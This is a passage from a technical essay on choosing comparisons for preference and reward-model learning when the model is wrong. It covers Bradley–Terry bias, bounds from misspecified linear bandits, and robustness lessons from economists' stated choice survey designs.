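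The classical criterion barely reflects the problem. Only differences between the three scores matter, so there are two parameters. When the answers are equally strong, every comparison has the same weight w, and the determinant of the information matrix is proportional to the sum of the pairwise products of the shares. That sum is 3 × 1/9 = 1/3 for the equal design and 1/4 for a design with two pairs, so the two-pair design has a D-efficiency of √(3/4), or 87%. If the model were right, about 15% more labels would make up the difference.

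Because the preference model is wrong, more labels only make the researcher more confident in a false conclusion. With 1,000 labels comparing A with B and B with C, the 95% confidence interval for A's chance of beating C is 64% to 74%.

The labels can't reveal the mistake either, because two score gaps can match any two win rates exactly. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) proves a general version of this for comparisons with a numerical outcome, such as a winning margin. If the answers are drawn as points, the compared pairs as lines between them, and the lines form a tree (a network without closed loops), then the test's residuals are exactly zero, so it can't detect a cycle in the preferences.

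In this example the equal design is D-optimal, so a researcher who follows the criterion avoids the problem. This changes if the researcher expects the answers to differ more in quality, for example if A should beat B 75% of the time and B should beat C 75% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A then beats C 90% of the time, and a label that predictable carries little information. With half the labels on A–B and half on B–C, the scaled variance of the A–C gap times its weight w is 1.92. This is less than 2, the number of parameters, so the two-pair design is D-optimal by the equivalence theorem, which also holds with these weights included. This design collects no A–C labels, so no amount of data from it could contradict the predicted 90%.

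### How a near-copy can change the winner

Pooling judges who disagree can make the target depend on which answers are in the candidate pool, even without a cycle. Suppose 55% of judges prefer answer X to answer Y. If these are the only two answers, X gets the higher score. Now add Z, a clumsier paraphrase of Y. Everyone prefers Y to Z, and the judges who preferred X to Y also prefer X to Z.

If the researcher asks about all three pairs equally often, X wins 55% of its comparisons. Y wins 72.5% of its comparisons, with 45% against X and 100% against Z. The model now ranks Y first and predicts that Y beats X 63% of the time, although X still wins 55% of their actual comparisons. If the two pairs that include Z get equal shares of the labels, X regains first place only when more than 69% of all labels compare X with Y.

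Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda score when every answer has its own free score and the two answers in each comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random judge prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Adding Z to the pool raises Y's Borda score because judges always prefer Y to Z.

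A language model asked for many answers to one prompt often produces near-copies of a few, and the number of near-copies of each depends partly on how the developers sampled and filtered the answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions of the embedding space. It requires the developers to decide which answers count as close.

The Borda rule doesn't apply to every design. An optimal design usually picks particular pairs, so different answers are compared against different alternatives. For example, in the two-pair version of the cycle, A is never compared with C, the only answer that beats it.

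### Which target should one want?

A natural choice is the best fit over the comparisons that the reward model will meet in use. By definition, no other θ has a lower expected log loss on those comparisons. If the researcher draws comparisons from the same distribution, the estimate converges to this target without anyone having to know how the model is wrong. This resembles Box and Draper's result that spreading measurements evenly over the region of interest minimises the bias. It is also a reason to take random selection seriously when the candidate pool resembles use. (Reweighting the labels can in principle recover the same target from another design, at some cost in variance.)

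Pukdee and colleagues found some evidence that this match matters. They trained a linear reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, then tested all four models on new comparisons from one dataset, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback ordered 82% of the test pairs correctly, and the others ordered 74 to 78% correctly. But the datasets differ in their prompts, answers and judges as well as in which comparisons they contain, and another reward model supplied the test labels, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gap comes from a shifted target and how much from imprecise estimates.

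The comparisons that will occur in use are also hard to predict, because the answers the reward model has to judge change as the language model trains. Halpern and colleagues note that strong training can turn even a small score gap into a large change in how often the language model gives an answer. Candidate answers collected before training may therefore represent only the early part of use.

A sample that matches use is right for predicting what judges will choose, but some developers may instead want to separate the effect of accuracy from that of length. In the accuracy example, suppose they regard the extra votes for long answers as a bias and want the true weight on accuracy, which is 1. If accurate answers are usually longer in use, a sample that matches use gives a weight close to 1.5. A design that balances length does better, giving 0.94.

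*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) offers a target that doesn't depend on the design. The target is the set of scores whose differences come closest to the true log-odds in squared error, with equal weight on every pair. In the three-answer cycle, these scores are always equal. But the researcher has to estimate the log-odds of every pair, and data on only two pairs contain no information about the third.

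### Can a wrong model still rank answers correctly?

Arguably, none of this matters much if the fitted scores put most answers in the right order. Bakshi and colleagues' results support this. When they corrected for the extra decisiveness between related language models, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.9999. No model moved more than three places, and no two related models swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so the error affected only a small part of the data.

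There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose the true probability of winning rises with the gap between two true scores, but not along the logistic curve. An answer with a higher true score is then more likely to beat any given opponent, so it has a higher Borda score. If each answer has its own unconstrained score and both answers in every comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks all the answers correctly even though its link function is wrong.

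A sparse design can lose this protection. Suppose five answers have true scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and one verdict in ten is again a coin toss. Judges compare only 0 with 1, 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and 0 with 4. Each one-point comparison produces a fitted gap of 0.885, which places the answer with a true score of 3 at 2.66 above the lowest answer. The four-point comparison places the best answer only 2.65 above the lowest. The fit therefore ranks the second-best answer first, although judges would prefer the best answer to it 71% of the time.

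Pooled disagreement can also change the order, as with X, Y and Z, but the resulting loss in average value is limited. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) bounds this loss when each judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, with a score gap equal to β times the difference in how much the judge values two answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The best answer's average value is then at most (β/2)²((1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β))² times that of the answer with the highest Borda score. This factor is 1.17 for β = 1, where judges are very noisy, and 6.4 for β = 5, which is a weak guarantee. The result covers any distribution of answers, but not arbitrary choices of pairs.

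Reward models that share weights between answers have even less protection. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues about rewards that are weighted sums of features. Even if the researcher observes every judge's preference on every pair, the fitted reward can rank one answer above another that every judge prefers. This happens because the same weights must fit all the comparisons, and the others can outweigh the unanimous one. The theorem doesn't show how common such cases are. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a reversal without shared weights. In its example, the true log-odds favour one pair of answers over another pair on average, but the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the second pair the higher average score.

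The design doesn't affect the target if the model is correct and the comparisons asked are enough to determine θ. The same is true if the model is flexible enough to match the true probability of every relevant comparison and each of those comparisons gets some labels. *Differential Voting* (2026) notes that the logistic loss recovers the majority's choice in the simplest case, a single pair, and that the Borda-like behaviour appears only when the fit combines several pairs.

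With a small budget, sampling noise may hide the design's effect on the target. In the cycle with shares of 40%, 40% and 20%, A's fitted score converges to 0.20 above C's, while the equal design gives them equal scores. With 100 labels, the standard error of that gap is about 0.32, which is larger than the gap. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is about 0.03, and nearly all the remaining difference between the two designs comes from the choice of comparisons.

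## How much can a small model error grow when there are many features?

The worked examples so far had only a few parameters, but a reward model built on a language model's embedding can have thousands. Researchers have studied the effect of many features in a problem called the misspecified linear bandit. A learner queries some of k options and sees a numerical reward each time. Every option has a vector x of d features, and its average reward is xᵀθ + δ(x), where δ(x) is the error of the linear model. The learner doesn't know θ or δ(x), but δ(x) lies between −ε and ε for every option. When we limited the error at each point in this way earlier, the safest way to estimate a line was to measure at the two ends.

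In preference learning, an option could be a comparison between two answers, and its reward could be the difference between their scores. Judges give verdicts instead of numbers, which makes the problem harder, so it makes sense to start with the numerical case.

### Where the factor √d comes from

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, work out how far least squares can go wrong. Suppose option i gets a share ξᵢ of the queries, and there are enough queries for the noise to average out. The estimate is then

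θ̂ = M⁻¹ Σᵢ ξᵢ xᵢ(xᵢᵀθ + δᵢ), with M = Σᵢ ξᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The terms with θ add up to M⁻¹Mθ, which is just θ. What remains is the bias of the prediction for an option x:

bias(x) = Σᵢ ξᵢ δᵢ xᵀM⁻¹xᵢ.

In the worst case, every δᵢ is as large as allowed and has whichever sign adds to the total. Therefore

|bias(x)| ≤ ε Σᵢ ξᵢ |xᵀM⁻¹xᵢ|.

The sum on the right is a weighted average of absolute values. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can't exceed the square root of the weighted average of the squares:

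Σᵢ ξᵢ |xᵀM⁻¹xᵢ| ≤ √(Σᵢ ξᵢ (xᵀM⁻¹xᵢ)²) = √(xᵀM⁻¹MM⁻¹x) = √(xᵀM⁻¹x).

The expression under the last root is the scaled variance of the prediction. By the equivalence theorem, a G-optimal design keeps this variance at or below d for every option, so the bias is at most ε√d.

With 4,096 features and ε = 0.01, the bound is 64 × 0.01 = 0.64. If the rewards were score gaps in the Bradley–Terry model, an error of 0.01 would turn an even comparison into one of 50.25%, and an error of 0.64 would turn it into one of 65%. The prediction can differ from the true reward by up to 0.65, because the linear model itself may be off by another 0.01 at x. A learner who picks the option with the highest prediction could therefore choose one whose true reward is 1.30 below the best. This guarantee adds no information if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, since they then can't differ by more than 1.

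A small example reaches the bound exactly. Suppose there are four features, each equal to 1 or −1, and the learner queries these options equally often:

(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, −1, −1, 1).

M is the identity matrix, and the scaled variance is 4 for every possible option, so the design is G-optimal. To predict the reward of (1, 1, 1, −1), least squares adds the first three rewards, subtracts the fourth and halves the result. If the model is off by ε for the first three options and by −ε for the fourth, the prediction is off by 2ε, or ε√4. With 4,096 features, the same construction gives each of 4,096 rewards a weight of 1/64 or −1/64 in the prediction.

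Extra queries don't reduce this bias. With n queries and noise of variance 1, the standard error of any prediction is at most √(d/n), and the bias is at most ε√d. These two bounds are equal when n = 1/ε², which is 10,000 queries here, regardless of the number of features.

An exact G-optimal design may need millions of distinct options, so Lattimore and colleagues use a slightly worse one, whose largest scaled variance is at most 2d. It needs at most 4d log log d + 16 distinct options (about 35,000 here), and the bound on the bias rises to 0.91.

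### Why G-optimality gives some protection

Most of the derivation works for any design, and it shows that the bias at x is at most ε times the square root of the scaled variance there. A G-optimal design minimises the largest scaled variance, so it also minimises the largest of these bounds. The design that protects best against noise therefore has the best guarantee of this kind against a uniformly small model error, and the researcher can find it without knowing ε.

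For the straight line from −1 to 1, placing all measurements at the two ends gives a bound of 1.41ε, while the actual worst bias is ε. Spreading them evenly gives a bound of 2ε, while the actual worst bias is 1.67ε. The bounds are loose but rank the two designs correctly. However, minimising a bound doesn't always minimise the bias itself.

This is consistent with Box and Draper. For the earlier parabola with curvature 0.1, ε is 0.05. The fitted line misses the curve by up to 0.10 with the two ends, where the guarantee is 0.12, and by up to 0.067 with the even spread, where the guarantee is 0.15. The even spread does better on this smooth curve, but the guarantees also cover departures that jump abruptly.

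A more serious problem arises when the model is much worse for some options than for others. The guarantee depends on the largest error anywhere, and G-optimal designs put their queries at the extremes of the pool. Suppose a straight line is exactly right except in the last 5% of the interval, near x = 1, where the true rewards are 0.5 lower. Measuring only at the two ends gives a bias of 0.25 in the middle, while spreading the measurements evenly gives 0.025. The bound still holds, but with ε = 0.5 it only guarantees a bias of at most 0.71.

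In preference data, the model error may well grow with the feature difference. In the earlier example where one verdict in ten is a coin toss, the true log-odds differ from the Bradley–Terry prediction by 0.11 when the feature difference is 1 and by 1.35 when it is 4. An optimal design that favours wide differences would collect many of its labels where the model's error is largest.

Whether the factor √d appears also depends on which error the researcher wants to keep small. Lattimore and colleagues contrast their problem with ordinary supervised learning, where the test cases come from the same distribution as the training data. There the average squared error is of order d/n + ε², so the number of features does not multiply the model error. This is because some θ has a squared error of at most ε² at every option, and least squares finds the θ with the smallest average squared error. If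 the researcher picks comparisons at random from a pool that matches those the model will face in use, a model error of 0.01 therefore adds only about 0.01 to the error on a typical comparison. But training steers the language model towards high-scoring answers, including those whose scores are too high.

### What no method can achieve

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) showed in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that even a cleverer method than least squares can't avoid the factor √d in the worst case. They considered a learner who makes H choices in a row and collects a reward along the way. In their hardest case, each choice has two alternatives, and only one sequence of choices earns a reward of 1, while all the others earn 0.

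In this case, the options' feature vectors are nearly orthogonal, so the inner product of any two is close to zero. A d-dimensional space can hold exponentially many such vectors. If θ equals the winning option's feature vector, the linear model predicts about 1 for the winner and about 0 for every other option. So an accurate linear model exists whichever option wins. But querying a losing option returns 0, which shows only that it isn't the winner.

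Suppose linear functions of d features approximate the value of every strategy to within ε. Their theorem states that any method that finds a strategy within 1/2 of the best with probability 0.9 needs a number of attempts of at least the order of the smallest of three quantities: the number of states, 2^H, and exp(dε²/16). This holds even without noise and even if the learner knows where every choice leads. With 4,096 features and ε = 0.01, the exponential is only 1.03, so the theorem sets no meaningful limit. With ε = 0.2, the exponential is about 28,000.

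Lattimore and colleagues adapted the argument to bandits, where a single choice earns the reward. They prove that, given k options and d ≥ 8 log(k)/ε² features, there is a set of features for which any method must query at least (k + 1)/2 options on average to be sure of finding one less than 1 below the best. The largest pool that Han and colleagues used had 160,800 pairs. For a pool of that size, with d = 4,096 and ε = 0.01, rescaling the rewards shows that one option can be worth 0.065 more than any other, and that finding it takes about 80,400 queries on average in the worst case.

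They also state the limit in terms of d. For any tolerated shortfall Δ above ε, there is a sufficiently large pool for which the average number of queries is at least

½ exp((d − 1)ε²/(8Δ²)).

| Tolerated shortfall, with d = 4,096 and ε = 0.01 | Fewest queries on average, worst pool |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 × 10⁵⁵ |
| 0.05 | 390 million |
| 0.10 | 84 |

Reaching an accuracy close to ε is therefore impractical in the worst case, but the number of queries needed falls very quickly as the tolerance approaches ε√d. About 35,000 noiseless queries are enough to find an option within 1.83 of the best in any pool with these values of d and ε. The lower bound shows only that the same number of queries can't guarantee an option within less than about 0.07 of the best. Both bounds grow with √d, but their constants leave a wide gap at this size.

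### When can the learner do better?

The error need not grow with √d when only a few features matter. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (Dong and Yang, 2023) studies the case where only s of the d weights are nonzero, and gives a method whose final error is proportional to ε. The method lists candidate models by combining every possible set of s features with a fine grid of weights. It then looks for an option on which two candidates' predictions clearly differ, and queries that option to eliminate one of them. The number of queries is of order (1/ε)ˢ times the number of ways to choose s features from d. With ε = 0.01 and d = 4,096, this is about 410,000 queries if one feature matters and 84 billion if two do, ignoring constants.

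Dong and Yang also prove that the number of queries must be exponential in s if the error is to grow more slowly than sε. If an error of order sε is acceptable, a number of queries polynomial in s/ε is enough. That error is smaller than ε√d only if s is below about √d, or 64 features out of 4,096. Developers who use embeddings have no obvious reason to expect so few relevant coordinates, because a quality such as politeness may be spread over many of them.

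A large gap between the best option and the rest also helps. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) show this in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* for regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option. Let Δ be the smallest gap between the best option and a worse one, and d the number of features. If the model error ε is below about Δ/√d, up to logarithmic factors, their method's regret stays bounded with high probability however long it runs. If ε is above that threshold, there are large pools in which any method loses about Δ per query until it has made about as many queries as there are options. With 4,096 features and ε = 0.01, the guarantee requires a gap of at least roughly 0.64, ignoring the logarithmic factors.

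Their method fits the model only to data from options it is still uncertain about. Repeated queries of familiar options add little information but let the model's errors accumulate. In a simulation with 16 features, 100 options, ε = 0.02 and a gap of about 0.18, discarding the data from these queries reduced average regret over 10,000 rounds from 405 to 236. A cutoff that discarded too much data raised average regret to 1,790.

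Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits*, reach a similar condition for a task closer to screening candidate drugs, which is to find every option whose reward is above a cutoff set a chosen distance below the best. Sampling from G-optimal designs succeeds if the model error is less than 1/(2√d) times the distance between the cutoff and the reward nearest to it. With 4,096 features and an error of 0.01, this condition requires every reward to be more than 1.28 from the cutoff. They add that a linear model doesn't help a learner who has no upper limit for the error. This is a problem for developers, who rarely know such a limit.

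The model may also be more accurate for good options than for bad ones. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, assume that the error at each option is at most ρ times its shortfall from the best option, so the error is zero at the best option. In each phase, their method queries a G-optimal design, drops the options that look clearly worse, and computes a new design for the rest.

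To see why this works, suppose ρ is small enough that every prediction is off by at most an eighth of the largest remaining shortfall. The predicted gap between two options is then off by at most a quarter of that shortfall. The learner can drop every option whose prediction is more than a quarter of the shortfall below the highest prediction without losing the best option. Every remaining option is then within half the old shortfall of the best. The largest possible prediction error also halves, so the next phase can do the same.

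This requires ρ to be of order 1/√d. An earlier conjecture held that a constant ρ might be enough, but *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) disproved it by showing that 1/√d is the best possible level up to logarithmic factors. With 4,096 features, the model's error on an answer 1 point below the best must be no more than about 0.016 points. For reward models, the assumption itself may fail, because very good answers may be rare among the candidates and the reward model may be least accurate on them.

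Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues also consider errors that change from one query to the next. If the learner follows a fixed schedule, an adversary can place the errors on the queries the learner will make, and the loss can be d times the total error. Drawing each query at random from a G-optimal design reduces the factor to √d when the adversary must set the errors before seeing the draw. A developer who worries about unreliable or hostile judges therefore has a reason to randomise the comparisons even after computing an optimal design.

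### What changes when judges give verdicts

The Bradley–Terry model uses the gap between two answers' scores. If each score is off by up to 0.01, the gap can be off by up to 0.02, which doubles the bound for 4,096 features to 1.28. The derivation also becomes approximate, because the logistic curve isn't a straight line.

A small error in probability can be a large error in score. If the true probability is 51% and the model's is 50%, the log-odds are off by 0.04. If the true probability is 98% and the model's is 99%, they are off by 0.70. Even in a pool of evenly matched comparisons, errors of one percentage point could therefore grow to a score error of roughly 0.04 × 64 = 2.56 in the worst case, enough for the model to predict 93% for an even comparison. The optimal design also bounds score gaps less tightly for lopsided comparisons. It limits the scaled variance times the weight w, so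 the bound is about five times as large for a comparison that one answer wins 99% of the time as for an even one.

Lopsided comparisons also slow learning. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) notes that preference problems inherit the technical difficulties of logistic bandits, where rewards are yes-or-no outcomes. Li and colleagues extend their method to such outcomes, and the main term in the number of queries is then divided by the square of the link function's smallest slope. For the logistic curve, the slope is the weight w. If the pool includes comparisons whose outcomes are 99% certain, this term is about 640 times as large as when all comparisons are even. Li and colleagues treat verdicts and misspecification separately, so their guarantee for a wrong model doesn't cover verdicts.

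The slope factor is partly avoidable. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes it from the bound by choosing the second answer in each comparison so that the outcome stays informative. This addresses the lack of information in one-sided verdicts, but the analysis assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, so it leaves open what happens when the verdicts don't follow the model.

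### Do real embeddings come near the worst case?

Du and colleagues argue that almost any randomly chosen set of features produces a hard case, because random feature vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, reply that the features in the example approximate the rewards well but are uninformative, since knowing the features of the losing options gives no hint about which option wins. Language-model embeddings are useful because texts with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so a verdict on one answer usually helps predict the verdicts on others. Van Roy and Dong's objection therefore seems right for most comparisons, although it doesn't rule out a few answers that resemble nothing else in the pool.

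The worst case also requires the model's errors to add up instead of cancelling. In the construction with 4,096 features, the prediction adds 4,096 errors, each with a weight of 1/64. If each error is 0.01 in size with an independent random sign, the weighted sum has a standard deviation of 0.01, compared with 0.64 in the worst case. Errors with a common cause are more dangerous. For example, a model that ignores length may undervalue all the longer answers.

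The problem may also be smaller than the number of features suggests. For wide neural networks, *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* describes a guarantee that replaces d with an effective dimension, which can be smaller. Developers can also reduce d. Cutting 4,096 features to 50 lowers the multiplier from 64 to 7.1, which improves the bound if the model error grows less than ninefold.

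Zhang, He and colleagues provide one test on real features. A neural network turned 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs into vectors of 512 numbers, and the learner had to pick the cat from each pair. The reward was 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog, so the gap was 1 and the theoretical threshold about 1/√512 = 0.044. They fitted a linear model to all the photographs and counted how many it predicted within a given error:

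| Largest error | Photographs within it |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15% |
| 0.05 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 83% |

Fewer than one photograph in five came close to meeting the theoretical condition. The same linear model still classified 83% of the photographs correctly, because telling a cat from a dog only requires an error below 0.5. When the researchers kept only photographs with errors of at most 0.1, more than twice the theoretical threshold, one of their two methods still stopped losing reward after a while. Performance was clearly worse when they raised the cutoff to 0.5. These features tolerated more error than in the worst case, but the model error was far from uniformly small. Telling cats from dogs is also much easier than judging which of two good answers is better.

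Researchers can directly measure how much a model error can grow in a particular pool. Lattimore and colleagues consider all linear functions that stay between −1 and 1 on the queried options, and find the maximum size such a function can reach elsewhere in the pool. For the straight line measured at both ends, this maximum is 1, because a line is never higher between two points than at the higher of them. For the four-feature example it is 2. If λ is the smallest maximum that any choice of q options can achieve, no method with q noiseless queries can guarantee an error below ε(1 + λ) on every option, and any error above ε(1 + 2λ) is achievable. Finding the best set of options is hard, but linear programming can compute the maximum for a proposed set. A developer could therefore check, before paying for any labels, whether a set of comparisons could let a small error grow by a factor of 2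 or of 60.

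## What happened when optimal designs met wrong assumptions in choice surveys?

Economists have used D-optimal methods to choose comparisons for much longer than AI developers have. They use them to design stated choice experiments, which are surveys in which people choose between hypothetical options. For example, a transport planner might ask commuters whether they would rather pay $10 for a 30-minute trip or $4 for a 60-minute one. The price and travel time of each option are called its attributes. Since the options are hypothetical, researchers can ask about a train line or medical treatment that doesn't exist yet.

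The usual analysis is the multinomial logit model. Each option has a utility V, which is a weighted sum of its attributes, and the probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ), with Vᵢ = Σₘ βₘxᵢₘ.

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model with the differences in price and time as features. As with comparisons of AI answers, the best design depends on the weights β, so researchers start from guesses, called priors. *Incorporating model uncertainty into the generation of efficient stated choice experiments* (Rose, Scarpa and Bliemer, 2008) describes three kinds. Some researchers set every weight to zero, which assumes that each option is equally likely to be chosen. Others use a single best guess for each weight, and others use a probability distribution over a range of values.

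Economists judge a design by its D-error, 1 divided by the determinant root used to calculate D-efficiency. A design with a 20% higher D-error therefore needs 20% more respondents for the same precision.

### A wrong guess about the value of time

Walker, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when the prior is far off in *D-efficient or deficient?*. Their designs were meant to estimate the value of time, the amount people will pay to save an hour. Each task offered a choice between two trips, with eight possible travel times from 30 to 72 minutes and eight possible costs from $1 to $22. Each design had 200 tasks, and most designs that needed a prior assumed $20 an hour. They computed each design's D-error for 15 true values of time between $0 and $100 an hour, and checked the results on simulated surveys of 400 choices.

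The random design drew tasks from all possible combinations. The orthogonal design kept the attributes uncorrelated across tasks, and a second version left out tasks in which one trip was both cheaper and faster. The Bayesian designs averaged the D-error over a normal distribution of values around $20.

| Design | True value near $20 | Higher true values |
|---|---|---|
| D-efficient, prior $20 | among the best from $10 to $30 | breaks down from about $50 |
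| Bayesian, standard deviation $6 | among the best | breaks down from about $50 |
| Bayesian, standard deviation $12 | among the best | breaks down from about $80 |
| Random or orthogonal | somewhat worse | breaks down from about $80 |
| Orthogonal, dominated tasks removed | close to the best | most robust above $50 |
| D-efficient, all weights zero | like random | better than random at $90 and $100 |
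| D-efficient, prior $0 | poor | poor over most of the range |

The D-efficient design for $20 an hour was among the least precise when the true value was below $5 or above $40. Its tasks clustered around trades that would be even at $20 an hour, such as paying $10 more to save 30 minutes. At $50 an hour those 30 minutes are worth $25, and in this model practically everyone pays, so their answers reveal little. Tasks with shorter savings stay informative over a wider range of values. At $50 an hour, 88% of people would pay $3 to save six minutes. But a task suited to that value, such as paying $21 to save 24 minutes, would provide 30 times as much information.

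These calculations assume that each dollar changes the log-odds by 1, which makes respondents very decisive. If each dollar changed the log-odds by only 0.1, 82% of people who value time at $50 would accept the 30-minute offer, and their choices would still be informative. The breakdown points are therefore specific to this example.

Walker and colleagues conclude that researchers should use efficient designs only when they have excellent priors, and that the random design arguably does as well as any. Their own results, however, favour the orthogonal design without dominated tasks, which are those where one trip is both cheaper and faster. With these attribute levels, 38% of randomly drawn tasks are dominated, and researchers can remove them knowing only that people like to save time and money.

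A small pilot survey didn't solve the problem. Walker and colleagues used the first 50 or 200 of 1,000 responses to estimate the prior, then designed the remaining tasks around it. For moderate true values, this gave less precise estimates than a single survey designed assuming all weights were zero, though it did better for extreme values. Designing the second stage around a distribution rather than a single estimate also helped.

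The results were less clear-cut for a real survey about when people in Copenhagen leave for work, which had three options and four main attributes. Walker and colleagues simulated 16,200 choices at a time and varied one true weight up to ten times its prior value. Some of the efficient design's standard errors tripled. The efficient design performed much like a random design when the priors for the weights on arriving early or late were wrong, and worse than the random design when the true cost weight was much larger than expected.

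Earlier studies had been more favourable to efficient designs, partly because they considered smaller mistakes. When Rose and colleagues changed individual weights by up to 50%, their orthogonal designs remained the least efficient. A 50% error around $20 covers $10 to $30, the same range in which Walker and colleagues found that the D-efficient design worked well.

### Designing for the wrong decision rule

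Van Cranenburgh, Rose and Chorus (2018), in *On the robustness of efficient experimental designs towards the underlying decision rule*, studied what happens when the researcher assumes that people maximise utility but people actually minimise regret. This is a more basic mistake than a wrong prior about the weights, because the model is wrong about how people use the weights.

In a regret model, a person compares an option with each rival on each attribute and feels regret wherever the rival is better. The version that van Cranenburgh and colleagues use has

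Rᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ Σₘ max(0, βₘ(xⱼₘ − xᵢₘ)),

with −R taking the place of V in the logit formula. A large advantage on one attribute doesn't cancel a disadvantage on another. This favours compromises, which are rarely much worse than a rival on anything.

Suppose three trips take 23, 33 and 43 minutes and cost €7, €5.50 and €4. With weights of 0.3 per minute and 2 per euro, all three have the same utility, so the utility model predicts that a third of people will choose each. In the regret model, with weights two-thirds as large (the usual conversion for three options), the regrets are 6, 4 and 6, and the predicted share for the middle trip is 79%. No utility weights can reproduce this, because the middle trip's utility is always halfway between the other two, which limits its predicted share to at most a third.

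A task that is balanced under one rule can therefore be lopsided under the other. Van Cranenburgh, Rose and Chorus found that designs optimised for utility can be highly inefficient for estimating regret models, and vice versa. Van Cranenburgh and Collins (2019), in *New software tools for creating stated choice experimental designs*, measured the loss for a survey about travelling by bus, train or car. They optimised designs under seven weightings of the two rules, 15 times each. When the researcher fits a utility model, designs made purely for regret have an average D-error of 0.274, compared with 0.229 for those made for utility, so they need about 20% more respondents. When the researcher fits a regret model, designs made for utility average 0.295, compared with 0.218 for those made for regret, so they need over a third more respondents.

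### When does a wrong assumption cause bias?

If the model is correct, a wrong prior makes the estimates less precise but does not bias them. Walker and colleagues confirmed that their random and orthogonal designs gave unbiased estimates for every true value. Their D-efficient design also gave unbiased estimates for true values up to about $60 an hour, but above that its standard errors were too large to show whether the estimates were biased.

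The losses van Cranenburgh and Collins report are also losses of precision, because they assume that the researcher eventually fits the correct rule. Fitting the wrong rule causes bias, because the best-fitting parameter then depends on which tasks are in the survey.

Differences between people can cause the same problem. Suppose half the respondents value an hour at $10 and half at $40. Each person follows the logit model, with every dollar changing the log-odds by 1. In each task, respondents choose whether to pay some price to save an hour. The researcher fits one value of time and one price weight to everyone.

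If the prior is $10, the D-optimal design uses two prices, $8.46 and $11.54, and the estimate converges to $12.10. If the prior is $40, the prices are $38.46 and $41.54, and the estimate converges to $37.90. A researcher with either prior would find it nearly confirmed, although the average value is $25. The model fits the data at two prices exactly, just as a straight line fits any two points, so the fit doesn't show that the model is wrong.

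Real surveys show a similar pattern. Walker and colleagues describe two studies in which the estimated value of time changed when researchers used only tasks with a narrow range of trade-offs. Fosgerau and Börjesson (2015) attributed the change to a model that left out differences between people. Ojeda-Cabral and co-authors (2016) fitted a more complicated model and concluded that preferences themselves vary with the choices on offer. If they are right, a more flexible model of differences between people wouldn't fully solve the problem.

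The design can also influence which model appears to be correct. In *On The Robustness Of Efficient Experimental Designs*, a 2017 summary of their work, van Cranenburgh, Rose and Chorus report that when a design was more efficient for a particular decision rule, that rule was also more likely to fit the resulting data best. The experiment had only 106 respondents. According to the description of van Cranenburgh's dataset, *Small value-of-time experiment, Netherlands*, each respondent answered ten tasks, including some from both designs, so differences between groups of people can't explain the result.

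### How economists make designs more robust

Researchers often handle an uncertain prior with a Bayesian design, which averages over possible weights. In the value-of-time example, doubling the prior's standard deviation from $6 to $12 raised the value of time at which the design broke down from about $50 to $80. The design was still among the best near $20, so the extra protection had little downside. But the researcher still has to choose the distribution, and even a standard deviation of $12 was too small for the highest values.

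Rose and colleagues also averaged over models. They considered five: the basic logit, two models in which people's weights differ, and two in which some options share unobserved influences. Each pair had one version in which a person's random component stays fixed across tasks and one in which it changes with each task. They made one design for each model, three designs that minimised a weighted average of all five D-errors, and two orthogonal designs. Every design had 16 tasks, each with two options and the possibility of choosing neither.

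Comparing each D-error with that of the design made for the same model gives these losses:

| Design | Extra D-error if the basic logit is correct | Average over the five models | Worst of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for the basic logit | 0% | 20% | 57% |
| Made for weights that change with every task | 78% | 34% | 78% |
| Averaged, equal weight on each model | 7% | 12% | 32% |
| Better of the two orthogonal designs | 122% | 76% | 122% |

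Averaging reduced the worst loss from 57% to 32%, but it required 7% more respondents if the basic logit was correct. The orthogonal designs did poorly, although the results in the table depend on the priors being right, which favours all the other designs.

Results were more mixed in simulated surveys, where Rose and colleagues measured how far the estimates fell from the true weights in samples of 100, 250 and 500 people. The equally weighted design beat at least 80% of competing designs for three of the five models. For the model in which weights differ between people but stay fixed for each person, it beat only 5%. A low D-error therefore doesn't guarantee accurate estimates in samples of these sizes.

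The same averaging works for decision rules. Van Cranenburgh and Collins minimise

w₁ × (D-error under utility) + w₂ × (D-error under regret),

where the weights reflect how likely the researcher is to fit each model. One of their mixed designs had a D-error only 3% above the best utility design and 7% above the best regret design. This was a particularly good one among many, but researchers can also generate many designs and keep the best before collecting any answers. They can combine both kinds of averaging too. In a smaller example, doing so kept the D-error low over a wide range of weights under either rule.

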